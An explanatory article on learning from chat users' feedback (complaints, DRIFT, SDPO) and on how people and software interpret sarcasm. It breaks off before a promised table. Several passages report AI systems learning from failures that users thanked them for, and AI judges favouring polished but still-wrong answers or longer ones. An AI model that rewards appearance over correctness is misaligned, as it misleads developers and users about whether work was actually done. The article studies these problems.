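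A later version of the reader first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs stayed close to the performance of a model trained on true outcomes. But the training data, while low in noise, was limited, and by day 60 the model did no better than one that judged its own work.

In a second simulation, customers asked for help but could not see whether the assistant had completed the task. The reader interpreted their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the resulting lessons came from failed tasks for which the customers had thanked the assistant. Better sarcasm detection would not have helped, because the customers meant their thanks, like a spreadsheet user who writes "Perfect" before looking at the totals column.

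### Using what the complaint says

A complaint may include details that a label of −1 leaves out, such as that the totals column lost its formulas. Liu and colleagues tried to use these details by having GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, write new responses to requests whose first response had drawn a complaint. In one version, GPT-4o-mini received the request, the failed response and the complaint. In the other, it received only the request.

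A reward model then compared the two new responses. Even when it could see the complaint, it preferred the response based on the complaint in fewer than half of cases (48% for LMSYS-Chat-1M and 44% for WildChat). When it saw only the original request, the figures fell to 19% and 9%. The fall makes sense, because a response tailored to a complaint can look odd to a reader who hasn't seen the complaint.

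Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations at a time. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer and harder requests from WildBench. GPT-4 scored the answers. These are the results for training data from WildChat.

| Training data | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
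|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praise and complaints as labels (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers that used the complaints | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on the complaints gave the best scores on the short questions, but on the hard WildBench questions it did significantly worse than training on GPT-4o-mini's answers to random requests. Most of Mistral's improvement came from copying a stronger model rather than from the feedback. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already detailed, and that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. Complaints that reflect only one user's taste may also have lowered the scores, since the researchers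 did not remove them.

Sarcasm does less direct harm here than in a polarity method. If software mistakes the spreadsheet user's "Perfect" for praise, it leaves the exchange out of the set of complaints. The developer loses a useful example, but the model isn't trained to repeat the failure. If the software recognises the sarcasm, the stronger model still has to find the error itself, because the user didn't mention formulas. "Brilliant, you deleted the wrong file" is much more useful because the user states what went wrong.

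### Treating complaints as examples of what to avoid

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) relies on complaints because they are more common than praise. Its data came from WildFeedback, a set of WildChat conversations that GPT-4 labelled using SPUR's rubrics. About 12% of the conversations contained dissatisfaction and 5% satisfaction.

They first trained on 491 pairs in which a user had complained about one response and been satisfied with a revised one. Then, in each round, they took a response that had drawn a complaint as the rejected member of a pair and had the current model write a new one as the chosen member. They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a chosen response *c* and a rejected response *r*, DPO minimises

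−log σ( *β* [ log(*π*(*c*) / *π₀*(*c*)) − log(*π*(*r*) / *π₀*(*r*)) ] ).

Here *π* is the probability the model gives to a response, *π₀* is the probability given by a frozen reference model, *β* controls how strongly the difference counts, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, whether or not the chosen response is better. Wang and colleagues assume that a new attempt will usually be better than one that made a user complain.

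Two rounds of training on all the complaints raised the WildBench score of the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 from 48.7 to 51.7. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers, its win rate rose from 37.7% to 46.6%, partly because its answers were longer. After a correction for length, the win rate rose from 39.7% to 42.7%, and training on the 491 starting pairs alone had already brought it to 42.1%. For the 14-billion-parameter version, the corrected win rate after two rounds was 44.9%, slightly below the 45.8% reached with the starting pairs alone. The WildBench improvement is better evidence that the later rounds helped, because the starting pairs had little effect on that score.

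The text of the complaints seems to have contributed little. In the main experiment, the model received the complaint and an instruction to improve before it wrote the new response. When Wang and colleagues removed both, the 7-billion-parameter model's WildBench score fell from 51.7 to 51.0. So DRIFT, like a polarity method, mostly uses the fact that somebody complained. The complaints may not need to come from real users either. With UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored by GPT-4, the same recipe raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 55.1 to 59.3, compared with 58.3 when it used real complaints.

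Training on responses that users liked worked less well. SPIN, which treats responses from a fixed set as the chosen ones, lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's WildBench score from 48.7 to 37.9 when that set consisted of responses that had satisfied users. Older models had written those responses, and one that pleased a user in 2023 may be worse than what a newer model would write on its own. Kleine Buening and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to imitate all the responses in WildFeedback, satisfactory or not, and its AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell from 37.9% to 18.9%.

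In the main part of DRIFT, a sarcastic "Perfect" that SPUR takes literally would be missing from the complaints. The same mistake could do more harm in the 491 starting pairs. Suppose the spreadsheet user complains about the formulas, the assistant fails again, and the user writes "Oh, much better, thanks." Taken literally, this is a complaint followed by satisfaction, so the second failure becomes the chosen response. A few such cases would also matter more among 491 pairs than among 10,000 complaints. Wang and colleagues don't report how many there were.

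### Comparing probabilities before and after the follow-up

Kleine Buening and colleagues call their method Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). It runs the same model twice over the response that the user received, once as usual and once with the follow-up added to the prompt, along with an instruction to use that future message as a guide. For each token it calculates

*Aᵢ* = log *π*(*yᵢ* | *x*, *o*, *y₁*…*yᵢ₋₁*) − log *π*(*yᵢ* | *x*, *y₁*…*yᵢ₋₁*).

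Here, *x* is the conversation up to and including the request, *y₁*…*yᵢ₋₁* are the tokens of the response so far, *yᵢ* is the next token, and *o* is the follow-up. *Aᵢ* is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of *yᵢ* with the follow-up and its probability without it. Training reinforces the token when the follow-up makes it more probable (*Aᵢ* is positive) and suppresses it when the follow-up makes it less probable (*Aᵢ* is negative).

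In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a YES or NO answer. The assistant writes "YES, water is wet", and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." A model that interprets the objection correctly will still give "YES" a high probability but will be less likely to continue after it. With invented numbers, if the objection lowers the probability of the comma after "YES" from 0.60 to 0.03, the comma's value is log(0.03 ÷ 0.60), or about −3.0. If the probability of "YES" stays at 0.90, the value of "YES" is 0. A polarity method would penalise the whole response, including the correct "YES".

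Kleine Buening and colleagues trained models on 14,000 conversations, which contained about 50,000 responses with follow-ups. They used WildFeedback, which is weighted towards conversations with signs of feedback, and then repeated the experiment with a random sample from WildChat. The results for Qwen3-8B were as follows.

| Benchmark | Before training | After WildFeedback | After random WildChat |
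|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (mathematics and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, and they shrink or disappear without the filtering. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval 2, from 37.9 to 46.1, but its score on mathematics and coding fell from 9.0 to 7.8. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that SDPO works best when the model can already interpret follow-ups reliably.

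The method handles irrelevant messages well. When a user asked for an email to a colleague and then wrote "What is 27*4?", the method gave the email's tokens values close to zero. A method that treats a change of topic as a sign of satisfaction would have rewarded the email.

SDPO also has a theoretical justification. Under idealised assumptions, the log-ratio for a whole response equals the reward that the user privately assigns to it, minus a normalising term. One assumption is that the model treats the follow-up as Bayesian evidence about which response came before it. On its own, this assumption would favour the responses that users complain about. "I said YES or NO only" is most likely to follow the kind of response it objects to, so a strict Bayesian would find that response more probable after reading the complaint. The proof avoids this by also assuming that users choose their messages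 according to the reward those messages carry. In practice, SDPO depends on the model following the instruction to treat the follow-up as guidance.

### What SDPO would do with sarcasm

Kleine Buening and colleagues report no test with sarcastic follow-ups, so we can only infer the likely effect from their method. A model that took "Brilliant" literally in "Brilliant, you deleted the wrong file" could still learn that it deleted the wrong file. Training would probably then make the tokens that specified that file less likely. SDPO should therefore work better than a polarity method on sarcasm that also states the problem.

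The spreadsheet reply doesn't state the problem, so a model that recognised the sarcasm would still have to work out what had gone wrong before it could suppress the right tokens. A model that took the reply literally might raise the probability of the whole response, including the steps that overwrote the formulas. But the literal reading might also help by accident. If the model knows that people usually want to keep their formulas, a prompt asking for a response worthy of "Perfect" could make overwriting them less likely.

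The order of SDPO's prompt could also cause a model that recognises sarcasm in conversation to miss it in training. In an ordinary conversation, the model has already read the failed response when it reaches "Perfect" and can notice that the two don't fit. SDPO's prompt puts the follow-up before the response, so the model reads the praise before the failure.

SDPO can also learn from very little data, which is useful if the reading is right. In a test with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, Qwen3-4B's answers beat those of the untrained version more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions. An assistant that adapts to one person this way could pick up a bad habit just as fast from a user who is often sarcastic. In a model shared by many people, other users' reactions would dilute the effect.

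*Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) describes a related method for agents, systems that carry out actions such as editing files. The method reassesses each recorded action in light of its observed result. If that result included a check showing that the formulas had disappeared, the user's tone would not matter to this reassessment.

### Does the feedback help?

Liu and colleagues concluded that user feedback is a noisy signal for training, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues argued in 2026 that it is useful and that automated evaluation hides its value. They had a large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, revise flawed responses, once with the user's feedback and once without. Some of the flaws came from real conversations, and the researchers planted the others, for example by removing the condition from a database command so that it would delete every user account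 instead of only the inactive ones. An automated checker decided whether each revision had fixed the problem.

| Type of flaw | Model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Large | 86% | 96% |
| Planted | Small | 49% | 81% |
| Real | Large | 70% | 89% |
| Real | Small | 26% | 53% |

For the planted flaws, the feedback in this table explained how to fix the error. Stating only that the response was wrong helped much less, adding about 3 percentage points for the large model and 10 for the small one. A developer could expect roughly that much at most from the spreadsheet user's "Perfect", even after recognising the sarcasm, because the message reveals only that something was wrong.

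Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge which of the two revisions was better. They looked at real cases in which, according to the checker, only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem. The judge chose that revision in 34% of the large model's 215 cases and 54% of the small model's 274. Revisions made without feedback tended to polish the style, which seemed to make the judge more likely to choose them. The judge also did poorly on errors that models could not find unaided, which are the errors for which feedback is most valuable.

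The evidence from real conversations is weaker than it looks from these numbers. When human annotators reviewed a sample of the checker's decisions, agreement was good for planted flaws (a kappa of 0.81) but much lower for real ones (0.24). If the checker and the annotators each judged 80% of revisions successful, for example, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.24 would mean they agreed about 76% of the time. They would disagree on about one revision in four, while the measured benefit of feedback for the large model was 19 percentage points.

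Random mistakes by the checker would not create such a benefit, but biased ones could. The checker is given the user's complaint and judges whether the revision addresses it. A model that is also given the complaint can pass by doing what the user asked, even if the user was wrong. When the complaint is only "that's incorrect", the checker has no information about what a correct fix would be. The rise from 70% to 89% therefore shows that models respond to complaints, but it is weaker evidence that their answers became more accurate.

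The 215 cases where the judge appeared to fail are ones where the checker preferred the revision made with feedback, so they probably include some where the checker was wrong and the judge was right. The planted flaws give firmer evidence of a problem with the judge. In the large model's 205 decisive cases with planted flaws, the judge chose the corrected response only 55% of the time and the response that still contained the error 39% of the time.

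This explains part of what Liu and colleagues found. Without the complaint, which the judge in the 2026 study also lacked, their reward model strongly preferred answers written from scratch. But when they gave the model the complaint, the answers that used it still won slightly less than half the time. Missing information can't explain that result, although a preference for polished style might.

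Don-Yehiya and colleagues also did not train any models. They expect that what helps a model revise a response will help in training too, but a revision only has to suit one conversation, while training affects responses to every user. Their experiment doesn't cover misread sarcasm either, because they discarded all feedback their software had classed as positive.

The training results from SDPO and DRIFT are more direct evidence, but many of them depend on language models as judges, which may reward length and style. IFEval and MMLU-Pro avoid this problem because programs can check whether an answer obeys an instruction or matches the answer key. SDPO improved Qwen3-8B by 1.1 points on IFEval and 0.8 points on MMLU-Pro. Unlike Cursor, none of these researchers tested the retrained model on real users to see whether they complained less.

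## Why do people say the opposite of what they mean, and how do listeners understand it?

A user who writes "Great job" after a failure expects the reader to reject the literal meaning. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how the reader infers the criticism. But all their theories require the reader to know something about the situation, and software that reads feedback often has little information beyond the words.

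### Flouting, echoing and pretending

In the classic account, *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice argues that people in conversation assume others are cooperating. Cooperating includes not saying what you believe to be false. A speaker can flout this rule by breaking it so openly that nobody suspects deception. Suppose a man's friend X has betrayed his secret to a business rival, and the man tells people who know about it, "X is a fine friend." They know he doesn't believe this, and he knows they know. Unless he is talking pointlessly, he must mean something related to his words, and the most obvious candidate is the opposite, that X is not a fine friend.

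This explains "Great job" fairly well, but the contradictory of "great" is only "not great", which would also describe a mediocre job. Sarcastic users usually mean something worse. For *Sarcasm SIGN* (Peled and Reichart, 2017), five paid writers each restated the tweet "What a great way to end my night" without the sarcasm. They agreed that the night had ended badly, but their versions ranged from "What a horrible way to end a night" to "Well that wasn't the night I was hoping for". Barnden argues that listeners use clues to guess how strongly the speaker feels, and work out from that how bad the speaker thinks things are, rather than simply turning "wonderful" into "terrible".

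Grice's account also doesn't explain why it would ever be rational to say the opposite of the truth, as Kao and Goodman (2015) note in *Let's talk (ironically) about the weather*.

In *Irony and the Use-Mention Distinction*, Sperber and Wilson (1981) argue that an ironic speaker mentions a thought in order to express an attitude towards it, just as someone who says that "Rome" has four letters mentions the word without using it to talk about the city. Giora (1995), in *On Irony & Negation*, quotes their later wording, in which the speaker "dissociates herself from the opinion echoed with accompanying ridicule or scorn". A user who says "Great job" after an assistant fails might be echoing the assistant's claim to have finished, or just their own hope that it would. The user is mocking that claim or hope as well as reporting the failure.

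Unlike Grice's theory, this one predicts that people will recognise irony more readily when there is something earlier for it to echo. Jorgensen, Miller and Sperber (1984) tested this with a reading task in *Test of the Mention Theory of Irony*, and the results favoured the echo theory.

*On the Pretense Theory of Irony* (Clark and Gerrig, 1984) proposes instead that the speaker pretends to be someone with poor judgment, talking to an imagined audience that takes the remark as sincere. The speaker expects the real listeners to recognize the pretense. On this view, the user who writes "Great job" is playing a customer foolish enough to be pleased with a broken spreadsheet. A classifier that labels the message as praise takes it as sincere, as the imagined audience would.

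The theories differ more on "Thanks for the detailed answer", written after a one-word reply. Thanking someone isn't a claim, so it can't be negated. To apply Grice's account, the listener has to find the false assumption in the thanks, that the answer was detailed, and negate that. The other two theories need no such adjustment, since the user is either echoing the hope of a detailed answer or pretending to be grateful for a single word. This message should also be easier for software to interpret than the spreadsheet user's "Perfect", because the one-word reply is in the transcript.

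Suppose the spreadsheet user asks, "Do you charge extra for deleting formulas?" This question has no clear opposite. Grice could say that it flouts the rule to be relevant, since nobody needs the price, but that tells the listener only that the user means something else. To apply the echo theory, we have to suppose that the user is mocking the idea of deletion as a service, although nobody has expressed that idea. Pretence explains the question most naturally, because the user is playing a customer who thinks the deletion is a premium feature. But almost any odd remark can be described as pretence, so the theory risks predicting very little. Developers can't interpret this question by reversing the polarity of the user's words, because the words are neutral.

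Grice is the most explicit about what the listener must know. He says the relevant facts must be available to both people, and both must know or assume that they are. A colleague looking at the spreadsheet meets this condition, unlike an assistant that hasn't noticed the missing formulas.

### Exaggeration, teasing and ironic praise

Some non-literal language changes the strength of a statement without reversing its polarity. Hyperbole, as in "That took a million years", overstates something, while understatement plays it down. Grice's example of understatement is saying that a man who broke up all the furniture "was a little intoxicated". A user who writes "That's slightly off" about a deleted database is also understating the problem. Software that takes hyperbole or understatement in a complaint literally will misjudge how unhappy the user is, but should still record the complaint.

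Friendly teasing is harder to interpret because the same words can also be criticism. A user who enjoys banter might say "Took you long enough, genius" after the assistant gives a correct answer, while a user who is about to give up might say it after the assistant's fifth attempt. The second case counts as sarcasm because the user is criticising the assistant.

Ironic praise uses negative words to express approval. A user who writes "You terrible machine, that's perfect" is pleased, but software that gives too much weight to "terrible" would penalise a good response. The second half of the sentence makes the user's meaning clear, which "You're terrible" alone would not do.

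People understand ironic praise well when they can see what it refers to. Kao and Goodman showed 59 people pictures of the weather and told them what a woman had said while looking at the same view with a friend. On a scale from 0 (definitely not ironic) to 1 (definitely ironic), participants gave "The weather is terrible" an average of 0.90 for one of the sunny pictures and 0.15 for one of the bad-weather pictures.

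In ordinary life, though, people use irony to criticise more often than to praise. The echo theory explains this well: people generally hope that things will go well, so after a failure a speaker nearly always has a positive expectation to echo. Ironic praise, such as "Terrible job" after a success, works if the user had earlier said "You'll never manage this", but without such a prediction it may sound like a mistake or an insult.

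Irony can also soften a criticism or let the speaker deny having made one, but praise rarely needs softening, and a listener who takes ironic praise literally will feel insulted. Software that interprets feedback literally will therefore probably mistake complaints for praise more often than the reverse.

### Complaining without blaming

Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's politeness theory, developed in the 1970s and 1980s, explains why people hint at complaints. Its central idea is face, the public self-image that people want others to respect. Everyone wants approval (positive face) and freedom from being imposed on (negative face). A complaint threatens the listener's positive face, and a request to fix something also threatens their negative face. The speaker chooses how direct to be, as these versions of the spreadsheet complaint show.

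| Strategy | What the user might do |
|---|---|
| Complain plainly | "You overwrote my formulas." |
| Add appreciation | "Nice work on the duplicates, but the formulas are gone." |
| Show deference | "Sorry to be a nuisance, but could you possibly restore the formulas?" |
| Hint | "Is there a way to get this morning's version back?" |
| Say nothing | The user restores the file without comment. |

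According to Brown and Levinson, people move down this list as the threat becomes more serious. They express its weight as

*W* = *D* + *P* + *R*,

where *D* is the social distance between the two people, *P* is the listener's power over the speaker, and *R* is how serious the act is in their culture. Someone would therefore complain more directly to a close friend than to a new manager.

A hint lets the listener fix the problem without anyone saying whose fault it was. If the listener asks, "Are you unhappy with what I did?", the speaker can reply, "No, I was just wondering." Brown and Levinson group irony and rhetorical questions with hints because they also let the speaker deny having meant the criticism. Sarcasm and polite hints differ sharply in tone, but both make feedback hard to label because the user has deliberately left the criticism out of the literal meaning.

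An indirect complaint can even consist of sincere praise. Grice imagines a teacher writing a reference for a student who wants a philosophy job. The letter praises only the student's English and regular attendance. The reader knows that the teacher could have said more, and concludes that the student is no good at philosophy. A user who receives a broken program and replies "The comments are nicely formatted" is also complaining by choosing not to praise the program itself. A sarcasm detector would be right to find no sarcasm in this reply, since the user does think the comments are nicely formatted.

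### Are people as indirect with machines?

Brown and Levinson's formula predicts that people will be blunter with software than with each other, because a chatbot has no power over the user and most users probably don't think it has any face to protect. Some may keep their usual manners out of habit, or use sarcasm to amuse themselves without caring whether the chatbot notices.

Chat logs show that users often leave complaints unstated, but not necessarily out of politeness. Retyping a request may be the fastest way to get a better answer, and the user who wrote only "SHORTER" wasn't being tactful. The logs contain no matching conversations with human helpers, so we can't tell from them whether the same people would have complained more or less directly to a person.

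In *Implicature in Interaction*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) divide the implied meanings of messages to chatbots into indirect requests for information, indirect requests for guidance (such as "I don't know how to start this assignment"), and expressions of feeling. Larger models classified the messages more like people did, and participants rated responses higher when the model had been prompted to consider the implied meaning. But the researchers wrote the messages themselves, so the results don't show how often real users hint.

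Their categories would also hide some indirect complaints. Each message gets one primary intent, so "Is there a way to get this morning's version back?" would count as a request, not an expression of feeling.

### Calculating whether "great" means "bad"

Kao and Goodman modeled mathematically how people understand irony. Theirs is a Rational Speech Acts model, in which a listener considers why a sensible speaker would have chosen these words. The speaker chooses words by imagining how a literal-minded listener would interpret them.

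Earlier models of this kind could explain hyperbole. To explain irony, Kao and Goodman added another possible goal for the speaker, which is to convey how strongly they feel. Psychologists call this arousal. The other possible goals are to convey what the situation is like and whether the speaker is pleased or displeased. "Terrible" and "amazing" are opposites, but both express strong feeling. A speaker who mainly wants to show strong feeling could therefore choose either word and rely on the listener to know whether the feeling is positive or negative.

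The same calculation works for an assistant's response, which can be bad, okay or great. The illustrative probabilities below come from a simplified version of the model in the online textbook chapter *Inferring the Question-Under-Discussion*, not from chatbot users.

| Quality of the response | Chance that the user is displeased | Chance that the user feels strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 99% | 90% |
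| Okay | 50% | 10% |
| Great | 1% | 90% |

Suppose the response was bad and the user can say only "bad", "okay" or "great". How likely the user is to say "great" depends on their goal.

- A user who wants to report the quality never says "great", because a literal listener would get the quality wrong.
- A user who wants to show displeasure almost never says it. A literal listener would infer displeasure with probability 0.99 from "bad", 0.50 from "okay" and 0.01 from "great". The model chooses words in proportion to these numbers, so the chance of "great" is 0.01 ÷ 1.50, or 0.7%.
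- A user who wants to show strong feeling says it nearly half the time. The corresponding probabilities are 0.90, 0.10 and 0.90, so the chance of "great" is 0.90 ÷ 1.90, or 47%.

A few users are pleased with a bad response or don't feel strongly about it. Including them changes the last two figures to 1.3% and 43.5%. Kao and Goodman found that their model fitted people's judgements best when it gave the three goals weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. With those weights, the chance that a user says "great" after a bad response is

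0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.013 + 0.4 × 0.435 = 0.178.

The same steps give 0.152 after an okay response and 0.670 after a great one. The listener combines these figures with what they already believed about the response, using Bayes' rule:

*P*(bad | "great") = 0.178 *P*(bad) ÷ [0.178 *P*(bad) + 0.152 *P*(okay) + 0.670 *P*(great)].

The next table keeps the prior chance of an okay response at 10% and varies the rest.

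| Chance of "bad" before the reply | Chance of "great" before the reply | Chance of "bad" after reading "great" |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 70% | 7% |
| 50% | 40% | 24% |
| 80% | 10% | 63% |
| 89% | 1% | 88% |

The message is the same in every row, so the listener's conclusion depends on what they knew beforehand. In this model, "great" is always evidence that the response was good, because users say it about 3.8 times as often after a great response as after a bad one. Even in the last row, reading "great" slightly lowers the chance that the response was bad, but the earlier evidence of failure is strong enough that the listener still recognises the sarcasm.

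A program that sees only the reply is in a position like the first row's. If the assistant is known to fail 5% of the time, the program's best guess is that "great" is sincere. That guess will usually be right, but wrong for every sarcastic user. If the program checked the spreadsheet and found the formulas gone, its position would be closer to the last row's.

The listener needs to know both about the failure and why someone would speak this way. If we remove the goal of showing strong feeling and weight the other two goals equally, the probability of the answer in the last row falls from 88% to 19%. The most likely interpretation is then that the response was okay and the user was exaggerating.

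The exact figures shouldn't be taken too seriously, because real users have more than three words to choose from, and many would write "You deleted my formulas." The model also treats praise and criticism symmetrically, so "bad" after an almost certain success would get the same 88% chance of meaning "great". It can explain how people understand ironic praise, but not why they use it less than ironic criticism.

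Kao and Goodman's experiments support the main point. Before the test with Ann's remarks, they asked 49 other people to rate the weather in the nine pictures and say how Ann would probably feel about it. They used these ratings as the model's prior knowledge, and compared its predictions with how pleased participants thought Ann was after hearing each remark. The correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.45 for a version that took Ann literally and 0.84 for one that ignored her words and used only the weather. The weather was therefore more informative than Ann's literal words, which wouldn't usually be true. The experiment paired remarks with pictures at random, so it produced far more mismatches than ordinary conversation does, but mismatches are the cases that matter for detecting sarcasm.

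### Asking whether the speaker is being ironic

Kao and Goodman's method requires a list of feelings that speakers might want to express, and a suitable list for the weather may not suit a conversation about code. Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025), in *(RSA)²*, avoid this by having the listener consider which rhetorical strategy the speaker is using, such as literal speech, irony or hyperbole. The listener works out what the remark would mean under each strategy, then averages the results according to how likely each strategy is:

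*P*(*m* | *c*, *u*) = Σᵣ *P*(*m* | *c*, *u*, *r*) *P*(*r* | *c*, *u*).

Here *m* is the meaning, *c* the context, *u* the remark and *r* the strategy. Suppose "great" has only two possible meanings, "great" if literal and "bad" if ironic. If the listener thinks irony is 70% likely, then "bad" is also 70% likely. The listener still has to judge whether the user is being ironic, but no longer needs to know why.

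On Kao and Goodman's weather data, this model's probabilities differed from people's by 0.123 on average, compared with 0.128 for the model based on feelings. The comparison slightly favours the new model, because Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues gave it people's judgements of how likely each remark was to be ironic.

They also tried the idea on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small language model. In one scenario, a teacher says of a new student who did badly on an entrance examination, "This one is really sharp." Without help, the model gave a 99% probability that the teacher meant the student was smart, even though the text included the examination result. Over 25 ironic scenarios, it gave the correct meaning an average probability of 48%. When the researchers had it consider literal and ironic readings separately and then combine them, the average rose above 80%.

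Most of the improvement came from asking about irony. The version that scored best overall left out the further step of reasoning about why the speaker chose those words over others. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) found something similar in a guessing game that didn't involve irony. Adding Rational Speech Acts reasoning did not significantly improve language models' accuracy at interpreting clues, and the best models were close to human accuracy without it.

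Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues' method performed worse when speakers were sincere. On 25 literal scenarios, the unaided model gave the correct meaning an average probability of 0.95, but the best version of the new method gave it only 0.77. The model overestimated the chance of irony, giving literal speech an average probability of only 0.55 even when remarks were sincere. A system that interpreted feedback this way would recognise more sarcastic users, but it would also treat many pleased users as possibly sarcastic.

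## How accurately do machines and people detect sarcasm?

People who read strangers' tweets miss about 30% of the intended sarcasm. Software is less consistent, and the same detector can score well on one collection of messages and no better than chance on another. A score therefore means little unless we know where the messages came from and who decided which were sarcastic.

### Tags, readers and authors

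The easiest labels to collect come from writers who tag their own sarcasm, with "#sarcasm" on Twitter or "/s" on Reddit, and researchers can gather huge numbers of examples this way. But writers sometimes use the tag to name their topic ("#sarcasm annoys me!"), and many sarcastic writers never use one. Those who do may be worried that readers will miss the sarcasm, so tagged sarcasm could differ from untagged sarcasm.

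Other datasets rely on readers, whose labels capture perceived sarcasm. This often differs from intended sarcasm, which is sarcasm as the author labels it. In *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) looked at 1,832 tweets from an older dataset that had both tags and readers' labels. The readers, who saw the tweets without the tags, classed 58% of the tagged ones as not sarcastic. Some writers had presumably used the tag loosely, but the readers probably missed a good deal of sarcasm too.

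To learn directly what writers intended, Oprea and Magdy asked people for one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets they had already posted. Each person explained why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rewrote it plainly. A linguist then removed the unclear cases, leaving 777 sarcastic and 3,707 non-sarcastic tweets. None of them carried a sarcasm tag, so a search for tags would have missed all the sarcastic ones.

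Three readers then judged each tweet in a test portion, and the majority decided.

| | Readers saw sarcasm | Readers saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Author meant sarcasm | 61 | 26 |
| Author did not | 50 | 322 |

The readers recognised 61 of the 87 sarcastic tweets, a recall of 0.70. They also saw sarcasm in 50 tweets whose authors had not meant to be sarcastic, for a precision of 0.55 and an F1 of 0.616. They often disagreed with one another (kappa between 0.36 and 0.39), even though Oprea and Magdy had picked readers of the same gender and country to reduce such differences.

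Some of the missed sarcasm was probably impossible for any reader to detect. One person thanked a writer for being so entertaining at a book signing and added, "You did not disappoint!" The writer had in fact berated that person in front of a large audience, but someone who wasn't there has no way to tell.

These tweets cover more than sarcasm in the narrow sense. The linguist classed only 324 of the 777 as remarks that contradict the facts and criticise the person addressed. The others included irony without an obvious target, satire, exaggeration and rhetorical questions. Readers might be more or less accurate on the critical remarks alone, which matter most for feedback.

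Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, collected both kinds of label for the same messages. Their Conversational Sarcasm Corpus contains 7,040 replies by 188 people to situations involving an imaginary friend or colleague called Steve, who is often silly or annoying. In one situation, Steve gives a watering can to someone who owns no plants, and a participant replied, "Maybe I will use it as an outside shower." Nobody asked the participants to be sarcastic, and they rated the sarcasm in their own replies, on a six-point scale, only after answering every situation. Other people then rated the same replies.

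The people who wrote the replies labeled 31% of them sarcastic, and readers labeled 34%. The two groups could still have disagreed about many individual replies, and the detectors' results suggest that their labels did differ. Jang and Frassinelli trained three language models that predate ChatGPT (BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa) to predict either the writers' labels or the readers'. All three did better with readers' labels (0.69 to 0.73) than with writers' labels (0.65 to 0.68). This makes sense, because readers and detectors both have to guess from the text.

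For feedback, though, the author's meaning is what matters, because the developer wants to know whether the user was unhappy. A detector trained on readers' labels will learn the readers' mistakes.

### Detectors often fail on unfamiliar sarcasm

Jang and Frassinelli also trained each model on one dataset and tested it on others. The table gives F-scores for BERT when it was given messages without any surrounding conversation. The datasets contained equal numbers of sarcastic and sincere messages, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

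| Trained on | Same dataset | Replies to Steve | TV comedy | Debate forums | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to Steve (readers' labels) | 0.70 | – | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| TV comedy | 0.63 | 0.52 | – | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Debate forums | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.46 | – | 0.45 |
| Tweets (authors' labels) | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.59 | – |

The detector with the highest score on its own dataset, the one trained on debate forums, did worse than chance on all the others. This may be because sarcasm is worded differently in different datasets. An analysis of vocabulary found that sarcasm on the debate forums came with anger, swearing and other negative words, while sarcasm in the replies to Steve came with words of agreement and phrases like "oh my god". A detector trained on debates has learned to rely on anger as a cue, so it can miss a sarcastic remark without any, such as "Perfect, exactly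 what I needed today".

BERT averaged 0.71 when trained on all the datasets together, below its score on the debate forums alone. Pooling the datasets did not help, though more varied data might if it came from the right setting.

Oprea and Magdy found an even steeper drop when they tested seven earlier detectors on iSarcasm, their set of tweets labelled by the people who wrote them. The best detector scored 0.364, although the same design had reached 0.874 on tweets labelled by hashtag. Calling every tweet sarcastic would score about 0.30, only slightly less. The best detector found 79% of the sarcastic tweets, but about three-quarters of the tweets it flagged were not sarcastic.

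### Language models on text

Large language models know much more about the world than these detectors, and developers can ask them about sarcasm without first training them to detect it, which is called zero-shot use. In 2024, SarcasmBench tested eleven large language models on six datasets and found that they still did worse than smaller models trained for the task, according to Schmitt, Schwerk and Lempert (2026), in *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models*. GPT-4 was clearly the best of the eleven.

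*Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance* (Gole and Miranskyy, 2025) compared zero-shot and fine-tuned models on comments from Reddit's main politics forum. The models received each comment with the thread that preceded it, and a comment counted as sarcastic if it had a "/s" tag. The last two columns below are calculated from the reported accuracy and F1, which is possible because half of the 3,406 test comments were sarcastic.

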